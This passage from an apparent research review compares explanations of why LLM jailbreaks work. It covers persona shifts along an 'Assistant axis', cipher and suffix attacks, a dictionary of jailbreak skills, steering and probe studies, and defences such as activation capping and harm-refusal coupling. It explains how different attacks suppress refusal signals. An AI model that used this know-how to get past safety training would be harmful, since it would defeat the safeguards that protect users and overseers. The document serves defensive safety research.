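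*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in models the researchers had fine-tuned to be "evil", successful jailbreaks matching this character strongly activated a direction for evil, while failed direct requests did not. But the researchers measured activations while the models were answering, and a harmful answer might activate that direction whatever caused the model to give it.

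Models other than these three also drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models in long coding sessions and found that many drifted, mostly in their tone and how they presented themselves. Some drifted almost immediately, and one barely drifted. Lu and colleagues had found little drift during coding, but their conversations were much shorter.

### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models near the Assistant without steering them all the time. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position τ on the axis and changes an activation *h* only if it falls below that minimum:

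$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Let *v* be the axis scaled to length 1. Suppose *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the minimum τ is 5, and the activation *h* is (2, 1). The activation's position along the axis is 2×0.6 + 1×0.8 = 2, which is 3 below the minimum. The method adds 3*v*, giving (3.8, 3.4), whose position is 5. It leaves activations with a position of 5 or more unchanged.

The researchers applied this at middle-to-late layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3. They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of default and in-character answers. Harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

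This is good evidence that the axis influences these attacks, but the protection is partial. If a jailbreak worked 80% of the time, it would still work 32% of the time after a 60% reduction. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same kinds of tests they report, so the protection could be weaker against new attacks.

### What a role-play prompt changes

If role-play works by changing the character, the part of the prompt that describes the character should matter most. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by splitting their role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Across four models, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by only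 12.4 points.

That comparison added the persona last, when harmful answers were already common, which limited how much the persona could increase them. A scenario can also imply a character without naming one. Still, the result suggests that much of what people call role-play depends on the situation and instructions. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) also found that the same persona could make a jailbreak more successful on one model and less successful on another.

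Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how much the harm signal fades between the request and the start of the answer. In the late layers, successful attacks retained 75% to 80% of the signal at the request but only 9% to 14% at the start of the answer. Failed attacks retained 26% to 30% at the start of the answer. For Llama and Qwen, the role-play prompts lacked a standard system message that the plain requests had, which could have affected the comparison, but Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either type of prompt.

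To find the components involved in Llama 3.1, the researchers replaced the output of three attention heads in layer 15 with what those heads produced when the scenario was absent. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points. For the closing instructions, the same replacement had the largest effect in a layer 10 component that processes each token separately, reducing harmful answers by 33.3 points. Random groups of heads had no comparable effect.

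These components carry some of the role-play's influence, but the study did not identify one set that recognises harm and another that produces refusals. The researchers also could not trace a path from the components they found to the refusal. Editing the models to reverse the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so part of the restored safety came from a general tendency to refuse.

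### Encoded requests, other languages and suffixes

Encoded requests are harder to explain this way. The user openly sends the encoded text, so the model can identify the source correctly and still comply. The character explanation also requires the model to stop acting as the Assistant, and a cipher doesn't obviously make it do that. Researchers could test this by encoding harmless requests and measuring whether the model moves along the axis. If it stays near the Assistant while encoded harmful requests succeed, missing safety training would be a better explanation.

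Results from languages with little training data offer some support for the character explanation. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis in 31 languages in a Qwen 3 model. The rarer a language was on the web, the closer the model's default state tended to be to the role-playing end of the English axis, so a smaller shift might be enough to make it leave the Assistant character. In harmful answers to a translated persona jailbreak, the model had moved 0.057 units from its default in rare languages and 0.080 in common ones, after adjusting for the size of the activations.

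These averages cover only three rare and two common languages, and their margins of error overlap. Yoo and colleagues used a jailbreak that already contained a persona, so they did not test whether translation alone works by changing the character. Mismatched generalization would also predict the same effect, because rare languages probably get less safety training.

Optimised suffixes are the clearest exception to this view. Marks and colleagues doubt that a gibberish suffix makes the model expect the Assistant to be more willing to help. They think it exploits a "bug" that distorts how the model plays the Assistant, and that once the answer opens with agreement, the model continues in the same way. This explanation adds a second cause and relies partly on the idea of shallow alignment.

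*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) explains jailbreak suffixes by their effect on the model's attention, without involving characters. The study covered over 1,000 suffixes on Gemma 2, and many attacks failed when the researchers blocked attention between the suffix and the markers just before the answer, even when the answer already began with agreement. Those markers signal the start of the model's turn, but the experiment doesn't show that the suffix changes which character the model plays.

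### Role as a cause or a description

If "the Assistant" just means a model that behaves safely, every successful jailbreak makes the model stop being the Assistant by definition, and the explanation is circular. Lu and colleagues avoid this by using ordinary questions to define the axis, then showing that moving the model along it changes harmful answers. This makes the model's position on the axis a plausible cause of persona-based jailbreaks. To extend the explanation to ciphers or suffixes, researchers would have to find the same movement before the model answers and show that preventing it stops those attacks too.

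Misjudging a source and changing character may also need different fixes. A model that identifies every source correctly could still play a villain when a user openly asks for one. Keeping the model close to its Assistant character might not help against forged reasoning, which doesn't require the model to take on another character. Lu and colleagues tested activation capping, which is meant to keep the model close to the Assistant, only on persona-based jailbreaks and conversations in which the model drifts from that character.

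## The view that there are several weaknesses, combined in many ways

Each explanation so far fits some attack families better than others, and some researchers conclude that chatbots have several separate weaknesses. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes resistance to jailbreaks as a "multi-mechanism safety problem", meaning that attacks interfere with several stages of the model's processing.

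### Ways of dividing the attacks

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, sort most successful jailbreaks into three groups:

- Limited generalization: this is another name for mismatched generalization, and it includes encodings and rare languages.
- "Model psychology": the prompt uses a persona or the kind of trick that works on people, written by a person or by another language model.
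- Adversarial optimisation: the attacker keeps adjusting the prompt to raise a score that only roughly tracks success, such as the probability of an agreeable opening.

The psychological tricks overlap with competing objectives, while adversarial optimisation has no counterpart in the scheme of Wei and colleagues.

The labels in this division describe different kinds of things, so they don't establish three separate causes. "Limited generalization" is a fault in training, while "adversarial optimisation" is a way of finding prompts. A search program could find a suffix that exploits any weakness the model has, including one that persona prompts also exploit. Anwar and colleagues leave the matter open, asking how the groups differ in their effects inside the model and whether making a model robust to one kind of attack protects it against the others.

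Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, go further and argue that jailbreaks come from "fundamentally distinct model weaknesses". They keep the two categories of Wei and colleagues and add a third, lack of robustness. This category is for harmful requests that the safety data don't cover well enough, so a small change of wording can get the model to answer.

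They also list ten published attacks on text models that combine at least two of these weaknesses, and two of the ten combine all three. They expect such attacks to keep working against defences aimed at a single weakness. This is plausible, but it is based on classifying published attacks, and they did not test whether each defence stops only the kind of attack it targets.

How to sort attacks by weakness is also uncertain. Peláez-González and colleagues place attacks that force the chatbot to begin its reply agreeably under mismatched generalization, whereas Wei and colleagues used them as a leading example of competing objectives. Lack of robustness and mismatched generalization may also be degrees of the same problem, since the first means too few relevant training examples and the second means none.

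### From a shared result to a shared route

All successful jailbreaks end in compliance, but compliance can come about in several ways. To refuse, a model has to register that the request is harmful, turn that into a refusal, and keep to the refusal while it writes. If each step depends on the one before, the chance of a refusal is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = q_1 \, q_2 \, q_3$$

where each *q* is the chance that a step works, given that the earlier ones did. With invented values of 0.99 for all three, the model refuses 97% of the time. Suppose that a cipher lowers *q*<sub>1</sub> to 0.05 and a role-play prompt lowers *q*<sub>2</sub> to 0.05. Each attack reduces refusals to about 5%, and someone who sees only the answers can't tell the two failures apart. Restoring *q*<sub>1</sub> would stop the cipher and leave the role-play prompt as effective as before.

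The fact that different jailbreaks all get a model to comply is therefore no evidence that they share a cause. Comparing how attacks rank on different models is more informative. In the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, a role-play prompt worked better than encoding on GPT-4 but worse on Claude v1.3. If all attacks exploited one weakness and models differed only in how badly they had it, the stronger attack on one model should also be the stronger on the other. The reversal counts against this hypothesis but doesn't rule out a common cause, because Claude was apparently trained against role-play, and that training may have taught it to recognise such prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

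*HARC* offers evidence from inside the model. The researchers took successful prompts from three attacks on Llama 3.1 and measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in a late layer, before the answer began:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewording by another model | Suppressed | Active |
| Request hidden in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

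The three attacks had the same result but produced three different patterns, which is what we would expect if they worked in separate ways. The study used only one attack from each family, so other persona prompts may behave differently. It is also unclear why the rewording attack worked, since the refusal signal was active and should have led to a refusal. The signal in that layer may come too late or be too weak to determine the answer.

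Once the model was writing its harmful answer, both signals were strong for the persona and rewording attacks and moderate for the code attack. The researchers therefore trained models to activate the two signals together on harmful requests, before and during the answer. The average success rate across four attacks fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level on both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

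This repair could be fixing several faults in a single training run, since it acts on two signals at two stages and the training included ordinary practice at refusing. Its success against several families of jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence for a common cause than it would normally be.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues report that their probes of models' internal activity often failed on unfamiliar types of attack, which they attribute to different attacks working through distinct mechanisms.

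### A limited stock of skills

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) take a middle position. They accept that attackers have many tactics, which they call skills, but argue that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old ones. For example, two well-known attack methods both present a harmful request as academic work. The argument matters for defense because, if every new jailbreak could exploit a new weakness, developers would always be reacting to attacks they hadn't prepared for.

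The researchers began with attacks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated pipeline compared original requests with their jailbreak versions and listed 16,901 skills involved. Many were variations on the same idea, so the researchers compressed them into a "Jailbreak Dictionary" of about 397 basic skills, or primitives. Language models wrote readable descriptions of the primitives.

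*Adversarial Déjà Vu* tests whether old skills explain new attacks by dividing the attacks by date. It builds the dictionary from attacks before 15 August 2024, then uses it to try to rebuild the skills in later ones. The paper reports compression of about 35 to 1, which would correspond to roughly 13,900 skills. That number would make sense if the dictionary was built only from skills that predate the cutoff.

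### How dictionary learning works

Sparse dictionary learning looks for a set of building blocks from which every item in a collection can be put together using only a few blocks at a time. It works on vectors, so each skill first has to become a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, give the standard objective:

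$$\min_{D,\,\alpha} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{1}{2}\,\|x_i - D\alpha_i\|^2 + \lambda \|\alpha_i\|_1 \right)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the vector for skill *i*, and each column of *D* is one primitive. α<sub>*i*</sub> lists how much of each primitive goes into skill *i*, so *D*α<sub>*i*</sub> is the rebuilt vector. The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second term is λ times the sum of the sizes of the weights, which pushes most weights to zero. No column of *D* may be longer than 1, because otherwise huge primitives with tiny weights could make the penalty negligible.

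A common way to solve the problem is to hold the primitives fixed and find the best weights, then hold the weights fixed and improve the primitives, and repeat. To rebuild a later skill, the program keeps the finished dictionary and finds only the weights.

Suppose that a dictionary has three primitives, *A* = (1, 0), *B* = (0, 1) and *C* = (0.6, 0.8), and that a new attack has the vector (1.6, 0.8). Two exact ways of writing it are

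$$x = 1 \cdot A + 1 \cdot C \qquad\text{and}\qquad x = 1.6 \cdot A + 0.8 \cdot B$$

The weights add up to 2 in the first version and 2.4 in the second. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.20 and 0.24, so the method selects *A* and *C*. If every vector also had a third coordinate, equal to 0 for all three primitives and 1 for the attack, no mixture of the primitives could reproduce that coordinate, and an error of at least ½ × 1² = 0.5 would remain whatever the weights. A truly new tactic would show up as this kind of leftover error.

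### What the dictionary could rebuild

Rebuilding a later skill took about five to seven primitives on average. The researchers also scored how well the dictionary explained later skills as they built it from more of the earlier attacks. The score rose and then levelled off, which they interpret as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

A single skill combined five to seven primitives, so a later skill was rarely a plain copy of an earlier one. An attack usually uses several skills. The number of primitives per skill depends partly on the researchers' choice of λ. A larger λ generally leaves fewer primitives in use, and Mairal and colleagues note that no formula connects λ to the number that remain.

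Six primitives chosen from 397 can form more than five trillion combinations before their weights vary, so the dictionary might rebuild many descriptions fairly well. A useful control would be to have it rebuild unrelated descriptions, such as those of ordinary writing techniques. If it rebuilt later jailbreak skills much better, the case for reuse would be stronger.

The score may also level off because the grader can't detect finer improvements. Or the language models that describe the tactics may use familiar phrases for unusual ones, making later skills look more like earlier ones than they are.

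Data from ordinary users give a different impression. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to find 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in 16,854 prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Grouping tactics with similar definitions left 5,688 distinct ones. The first collection had 2,526 and the second had 3,903, so only about 740 seem to appear in both. Adding the second collection more than doubled the total, with little sign of levelling off. Many of these tactics could still be mixtures of the same primitives, which counting groups would not reveal.

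The number of tactics also depends on how finely researchers divide them. *WildTeaming* identified 35 tactics by hand from about 200 prompts. The count rose to 5,688 with a larger sample, an automated search and a particular similarity threshold, and a looser threshold would have merged more of them. The figure of 397 likewise reflects one way of summarising the attacks, and there is no reason to expect a model to have 397 corresponding weak points.

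### Shared tactics and copied tactics

The same skills might recur because models have a fixed set of weaknesses that attackers keep rediscovering, or because attackers read each other's work. In either case, a dictionary of skills from old attacks could explain new ones. But we learn little about the model from copied attacks, since an attacker who borrows a tactic has not searched for alternatives.

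People who write jailbreaks often copy earlier ones. *Do Anything Now* (2023) compared 1,405 jailbreak prompts by how many characters must change to turn one into another, and found 131 groups of closely related texts. Some automated methods also start from existing jailbreaks. AutoDAN, for example, evolves new versions of jailbreaks that people wrote. The attacks that Dabas and colleagues studied came from research papers, whose writers usually know the earlier methods well.

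Splitting the attacks by date doesn't solve this problem, because the later attackers could read the earlier papers. A better test would use attacks from people or programs with no exposure to published jailbreaks. If they independently developed the same skills, the cause would probably be something about the models.

Attackers can make new jailbreaks by combining known tactics. *WildTeaming* used a language model to build prompts from several known tactics at once. Against a 2023 version of GPT-4, this found a successful attack for 79.9% of requests, about the same as a standard method in which a language model revises its prompt after each failure (78.6%). It did better at finding different attacks on the same request. When the goal was to find between one and five of them within 30 tries, its average success rate was 60.1%, compared with 44.9% for the standard method. These results don't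 show that a model has a separate weakness for each tactic.

### Training on combinations

Dabas and colleagues used the dictionary to build a defence called Adversarial Skill Compositional Training. Ordinary adversarial training trains a model on examples of particular attacks. The new method applies several primitives together to a harmful request and trains the model on the resulting prompt, so the training covers many combinations of tactics that no published attack has used.

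They tested it on two open models, Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Compared with other defences, it reduced harmful answers to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns, and kept unnecessary refusals low. The trained model also resisted most attack families better than OpenAI's o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model from 2025, while refusing harmless requests about as often.

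The two features of the training that mattered most were the number of skills it covered, which improved protection in a way that more data alone did not, and the number of skills mixed in one prompt, which helped against complicated attacks. Models trained only on simple prompts could resist a single tactic but not several together.

The large benefit of training on more skills fits several weaknesses better than one. If all skills exploited one weakness and training repaired it, examples of a few skills should protect against the rest, and adding more should make little difference. But the benefit also fits a single weakness that training never repairs, if the model instead learns to recognise each kind of attack separately.

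The researchers say the unseen attacks mostly reuse skills from the training period. That is why the dictionary could explain them, but it also makes them a limited test. The result shows protection against new mixtures of known skills. Testing what happens when a tactic is really new would require an attack that the dictionary rebuilds badly.

### From descriptions to mechanisms

A dictionary of tactics describes prompts, but a cause of jailbreaks has to be something about the model. Hundreds of primitives could share a single cause, because a claim of authority, a fictional scene and a request for code could all weaken the same refusal signal. A single primitive could also have two causes, since the same persona prompt might suppress refusal in one model and keep another from detecting the harm.

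Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, compared the two kinds of description. Some of them also helped build the dictionary, so this is not an independent check. They ran 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers through a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each prompt. They reduced each activation to the two numbers that captured the most variation. Prompts from different families were often close together, even when their wording had little in common.

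This suggests that a catalogue based on text exaggerates the variety of jailbreaks. But prompts that overlap in two dimensions can be far apart in others, just as two aircraft at different heights can appear at the same spot on a radar map. Even 25 dimensions captured only 73% of the variation in these activations, so the activations don't reduce to one shared pattern. Some of the remaining variation may come from the subjects of the requests rather than from how the attacks work.

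Kang and colleagues also used the activations to choose training examples. Starting from one prompt, they repeatedly added the prompt whose activation was farthest from those already chosen, so that the set would not contain near-duplicates. They trained the model on 50 to 100 attacks chosen in this way and compared it with a model trained on attacks chosen at random. Each test had about 2,000 prompts, and the table gives the number that the model openly refused:

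| Training attacks | WildJailbreak, spread out | WildJailbreak, random | Mixed skills, spread out | Mixed skills, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

WildJailbreak is a public test set from the *WildTeaming* project, and the mixed-skills test comes from Dabas and colleagues. The spread-out selection did better at every size tested, but never by more than 37 refusals, or about 2% of the prompts. Activations therefore seem to contain some useful information about which attacks duplicate each other, but in this experiment doubling the number of training attacks made a much larger difference than choosing more varied ones.

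Researchers could test the common-cause claim more strongly by holding out primitives instead of dates. They would train a model on attacks built from one half of the dictionary, then attack it with prompts built only from the other half. Strong protection would suggest that the two halves exploit something in common, even if their descriptions are unrelated. Weak protection would be harder to interpret, since the model might have learned only the wording of the attacks it saw. Repeating the test with different halves would help, because separate weaknesses should divide the primitives into groups. Training on some primitives in a group should protect against the others in that group but not against the rest. The number of groups would be a better estimate of how many weaknesses the model has than the number of dictionary entries.

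## Whether different attacks leave the same trace inside the model

Two studies compared what different jailbreaks do to the activations of open models, and they reached opposite conclusions. Ball and colleagues concluded that attacks with little visible resemblance probably share an internal mechanism. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. Both took attacks from the 2023 experiments by Wei and colleagues, but they measured different things:

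| | Ball and colleagues | Kirch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack types | 26 | 35 |
| Harmful requests | 352 | 300 |
| Open models | 7, with 3 to 14 billion parameters | 5, with 3 to 8 billion parameters |
| Measurement | The average change an attack makes to the activations | Which attempts succeed |
| Main test | Reverse one attack's change and see if other attacks fail | Predict the successes of an attack left out of the training |
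| Result | Success rates fell from 100% to between 0% and 18% | Average accuracy was typically under 70% |

### Telling jailbreaks from ordinary prompts

Researchers can easily find a trace that jailbreaks share if they compare them with ordinary prompts. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained small classifiers to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts using the activations of eight models. The classifiers did well in every model, often from the early layers on. But some of the eight were base models, which have no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat, so the classifiers there must have detected something else about the prompts, such as their wording or length. The jailbreaks were also mostly personas and instructions to ignore the rules, with no optimised suffixes. Kadali and Papalexakis say that a clear separation at some layer does not mean that the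 layer causes the jailbreak.

A probe trained to detect harm can also respond to other features of the text. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One scored 0.933 at separating harmful from harmless prompts, but it also scored 0.792 at separating two collections of harmless prompts from each other. The other probe, which read an earlier layer, scored higher at separating the two harmless collections (0.866) than at detecting harm (0.643). A pattern that appears in many jailbreaks may therefore be unrelated to why they work.

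### Reversing one attack with another

Ball and colleagues computed each attack's direction from 282 requests, using middle-layer activations at the last token of the instruction. In the four models easiest to jailbreak, every pair of attack directions had a positive cosine similarity, and the average similarity ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across these models.

Any two directions in a language model might be somewhat similar, so the researchers computed two others for comparison. One came from translating the requests into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and the other from contrasting happy with sad statements. Both were less similar to the jailbreak directions than the jailbreak directions were to each other, though the gap was smaller in one model, MPT.

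These controls don't rule out that some of the similarity comes from the extra instructions most jailbreaks put around a request, since a translation adds none. The study's collection contained a closer match to the jailbreaks, the prompts with reversed rules from the 2023 experiments, which succeeded on less than 5% of requests in every model. Computing a direction from these prompts would show how much of the similarity comes from just adding rules to a request.

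Steering experiments gave stronger evidence. For each attack, Ball and colleagues took up to 20 successful prompts and subtracted the directions of that attack and of others, all scaled to the same length. In the four vulnerable models, the average success rate fell to between 0% and 14%, far lower than with a random vector. In three Llama models with stronger safety training, it fell to between 0% and 18%, compared with 57% to 85% for a random vector. Subtracting the direction from optimised suffixes stopped every jailbreak tested in three of the models. Adding jailbreak directions to plain harmful requests also made models comply much more often than adding a random vector did.

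Subtracting a direction may not undo what the attack did. In most of the models, the jailbreak directions pointed partly away from harmfulness, so subtracting them shifted the model's representation of the request towards harmfulness. Ball and colleagues also found that adding their harmfulness direction made models refuse harmless questions. A strong general push towards refusal could stop many attacks even if each worked differently.

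Counting how often the steered models refuse harmless requests would be a good check, but the researchers instead measured accuracy on a general knowledge test. Accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna and MPT models, by up to 5 in the Llama models, and by 16 in Qwen, where steering had stopped jailbreaks most reliably.

### Removing the harmfulness part

To find out what the directions had in common, Ball and colleagues removed the part of each that lay along the harmfulness direction. The cosine similarities hardly changed, but steering with what remained worked much less well in most models. The table gives the success rate of jailbreaks after each kind of steering, for five of the seven models:

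| Model | Full direction | Harmfulness part removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

An invented example shows how the two results can both be true. Suppose the first of three coordinates represents harmfulness, and two attacks shift the activations by (−1, 2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1). The cosine similarity of these shifts is 4/6, or 0.67. With the first coordinate set to zero, it is still 3/5, or 0.60, because most of the similarity comes from the second coordinate. But if the model's refusals depend only on the first coordinate, reversing the shifts in the other two will not restore refusals. Two attacks can therefore be similar mainly in ways that don't affect refusal.

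In most models, then, much of the transfer between attacks comes from suppressing harmfulness. What remained after removing the harmfulness direction still did better than a random vector, so the attacks may also share something else. In MPT, nearly all the transfer came from something other than the measured harmfulness direction. Ball and colleagues caution that a single direction may not capture everything a model represents about harm, so removing it may have left some of that information in place.

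The researchers found no clear link between how much an attack suppressed the model's harm signal and how often it succeeded. Hiding the request among several writing tasks, such as poems, caused some of the largest drops in the signal, but the version with poems succeeded only 30% to 63% of the time in the vulnerable models. In Qwen, a role-play prompt with a much smaller effect on the signal succeeded 96% of the time. An attack might only need to suppress the signal past a certain threshold. The researchers suggest instead that some attacks stop the model from refusing even though it still detects the harm.

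The study did not test long conversations or two encodings, Base64 and a letter-shifting cipher called ROT13. It did test simpler disguises, but replacing letters with numbers and symbols succeeded on only 7% to 19% of requests in the vulnerable models, and the researchers built steering directions only from attacks that worked well. This is a serious gap in the evidence for a common cause. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced professional testers, to test leading models, and 19 of the jailbreaks used ciphers.

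### Predicting which attempts succeed

Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict from the last token of a prompt whether the model would give a harmful answer. Half the attacks succeeded, so guessing would be right about half the time. On new prompts from attack types seen in training, the probes were right over 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically under 70% and often below the guessing baseline. Small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe, had the same problem.

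A probe can do well on familiar attacks without learning why any of them succeed. Suppose attack A works 90% of the time and attack B works 10% of the time. A probe that only recognises the attack, and predicts "success" for A and "failure" for B, is right 90% of the time. If an unfamiliar attack resembles A but usually fails, the same probe does worse than chance. Poor results on unfamiliar attacks could therefore mean that the attacks work differently, or that the probe learned to recognise attacks instead of the cause of their success. A fairer test would train the probe on equal numbers of successes and failures from each attack.

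For some models, the probes also had few successful attacks to learn from. In Llama 3.2, the median attack worked on 2% of requests, or about six of the 300, and the best worked on 14%. The median was 4% in Llama 3.1 and Gemma and 10% in Qwen 2.5.

The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training, where the probes did consistently better on unfamiliar attacks. The median attack on this model succeeded 26% of the time and the best over 90%, so there were more successes to train the probes on. Because the attacks had little safety training to overcome, their success may also have depended on something common to all of them, such as whether the model understood the prompt. The study can't separate these explanations.

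Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the models. Pushing the activations towards what a neural-network probe associated with jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers to 100 undisguised harmful requests. Pushing them the other way reduced harmful answers more than a simple round of safety training did. The probes had therefore found features that influence behaviour. But the test included no disguised requests, so it can't show that different attacks depend on different features. The researchers accept that there may be a universal feature their probes could not detect.

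### How both results can be right

A shift in the model's activations can help an attack succeed without determining which attempts succeed. Suppose a plain harmful request produces a refusal signal of 10, the model refuses whenever the signal is above 3, and several attacks all reduce it to about 2. Restoring the signal would stop them all, as in Ball and colleagues' experiments. But even with the signal at 2, some attempts would fail for other reasons. The model might misread a disguised request, or follow the required format so closely that the answer is useless. Successes and failures would then have similar refusal signals, so a probe would have to rely on details specific to each attack to tell them apart.

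That explanation works best for models that are easy to jailbreak. In four of Kirch and colleagues' models, the median attack failed at least 90% of the time, and many of those failures were presumably refusals. If one signal determined all those refusals, a probe trained on some attacks should have helped predict the outcomes of others. Their results therefore count against a simple version of the common-cause claim, though they are less conclusive because few attacks succeeded.

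Llama 3.2 3B is the only model that appears in both studies. Steering was least effective on this model, leaving an average attack success rate of 14%, and that test covered only 50 prompts from three attacks.

### The harmfulness-refusal plane

*HARC* offers another way to reconcile the studies. Of its three attacks, the persona attack suppressed the refusal signal, the rewording attack suppressed the harmfulness signal, and the code attack suppressed both.

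The results can be drawn on a plane, with harmfulness on the horizontal axis and refusal on the vertical. The coordinates here are invented, but their arrangement follows the measurements in Llama 3.1:

| Prompt | Position | Shift from a plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (5, 5) | None |
| Harmless request | (0, 0) | Not an attack |
| Persona attack | (4, −1) | (−1, −6) |
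| Rewording attack | (−1, 4) | (−6, −1) |
| Code attack | (0, 0) | (−5, −5) |

The three attacks end up in different places, but their shifts all point down and to the left. The cosine similarity is 0.32 between the persona and rewording shifts, and 0.81 between the code shift and either of the others. The average is 0.65, within the range Ball and colleagues found, so an average like theirs is compatible with attacks that work in different ways. Reversing one attack's shift could also stop another. Reversing the persona shift moves a rewording prompt from (−1, 4) to (0, 10), where the refusal signal is twice as strong as for a plain harmful request.

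The choice of layer also matters. The paper's measurements for the plane come from layer 27 of 32 in Llama 3.1, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles. Ball and colleagues worked in the middle layers, where the two signals are harder to tell apart and attacks on either may look the same.

One attack may not represent its whole family. The rewording attack in *HARC*, which revises the request repeatedly, suppressed the harm signal. Persuasion also rewords the request, but Zhao and colleagues found that it usually left the signal strong enough to detect in Qwen2. The persona result has better support because Chowdhury and colleagues also found that role-play leaves the harm signal strong at the request.

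Once the model starts answering, both signals recover, though less for the code attack, so the attacks look more alike. The researchers interpret this as the model recognising harm too late to stop. The evidence for that is limited, because they computed the answer-stage harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so harmful text should score high on it whether or not the model could use the information to stop. They also plotted each group of prompts at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look as strong as possible.

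Successful attacks may also rely on the same parts of the model to produce harmful text. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters in three open models, which made harmful answers much rarer under several jailbreaks. But any jailbreak needs the model to produce a harmful answer, so this result is only weak evidence about whether different attacks get past the safeguards in the same way.

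### Coupling the two signals

To train a model to activate the two signals together, *HARC* measures the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It calls the results *p*<sub>harm</sub> and *p*<sub>ref</sub>, and adds a penalty on harmful prompts when either falls below a chosen margin *m*:

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose *m* is 0.3 and a harmful prompt gives *p*<sub>harm</sub> = 0.4 and *p*<sub>ref</sub> = −0.1. The harm signal is above *m*, so it adds no penalty. The refusal signal is 0.4 below *m*, so it adds a penalty of 0.4. Harmless prompts are penalized when either signal is above zero. The method applies the same penalties to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer. It also trains the model to refuse harmful prompts in writing and to keep its usual answers to harmless ones.

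The researchers compared coupling with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table gives attack success rates:

| Attack | Llama 3.1: before | Refusal training | Coupling | Qwen 2.5: before | Refusal training | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewording | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
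| Code | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Average | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |

Coupling cut the average success rate by a factor of about 4.7 in both models. Much of that drop also occurred with ordinary refusal training, so it can't all be due to linking the signals. Coupling had a clearer advantage on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The coupled Llama model refused 3.5% of these and the coupled Qwen model refused 2.6%, compared with 23.9% and 33.9% after ordinary refusal training.

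The code attack remained almost as effective, and its prompts still looked like harmless ones inside the trained models. The persona and rewording prompts moved closer to plain harmful requests. We would expect this if coupling strengthens a link between two signals but cannot make a model recognise harm that it didn't already recognise.

The paper's own explanation is that activations at right angles to both directions give the training almost nothing to work with. The mathematics suggests otherwise. If θ is the angle between an activation *h* and a direction *v*, the sensitivity of their cosine similarity to changes in *h* is

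$$\left\|\nabla_h \cos(h,v)\right\| = \frac{\sin\theta}{\|h\|}$$

For an activation of a given length, this is largest when θ is a right angle. A more likely reason is that the training did not use the test prompts, and what the model learned from other harmful requests did not carry over to code that it represents as harmless.

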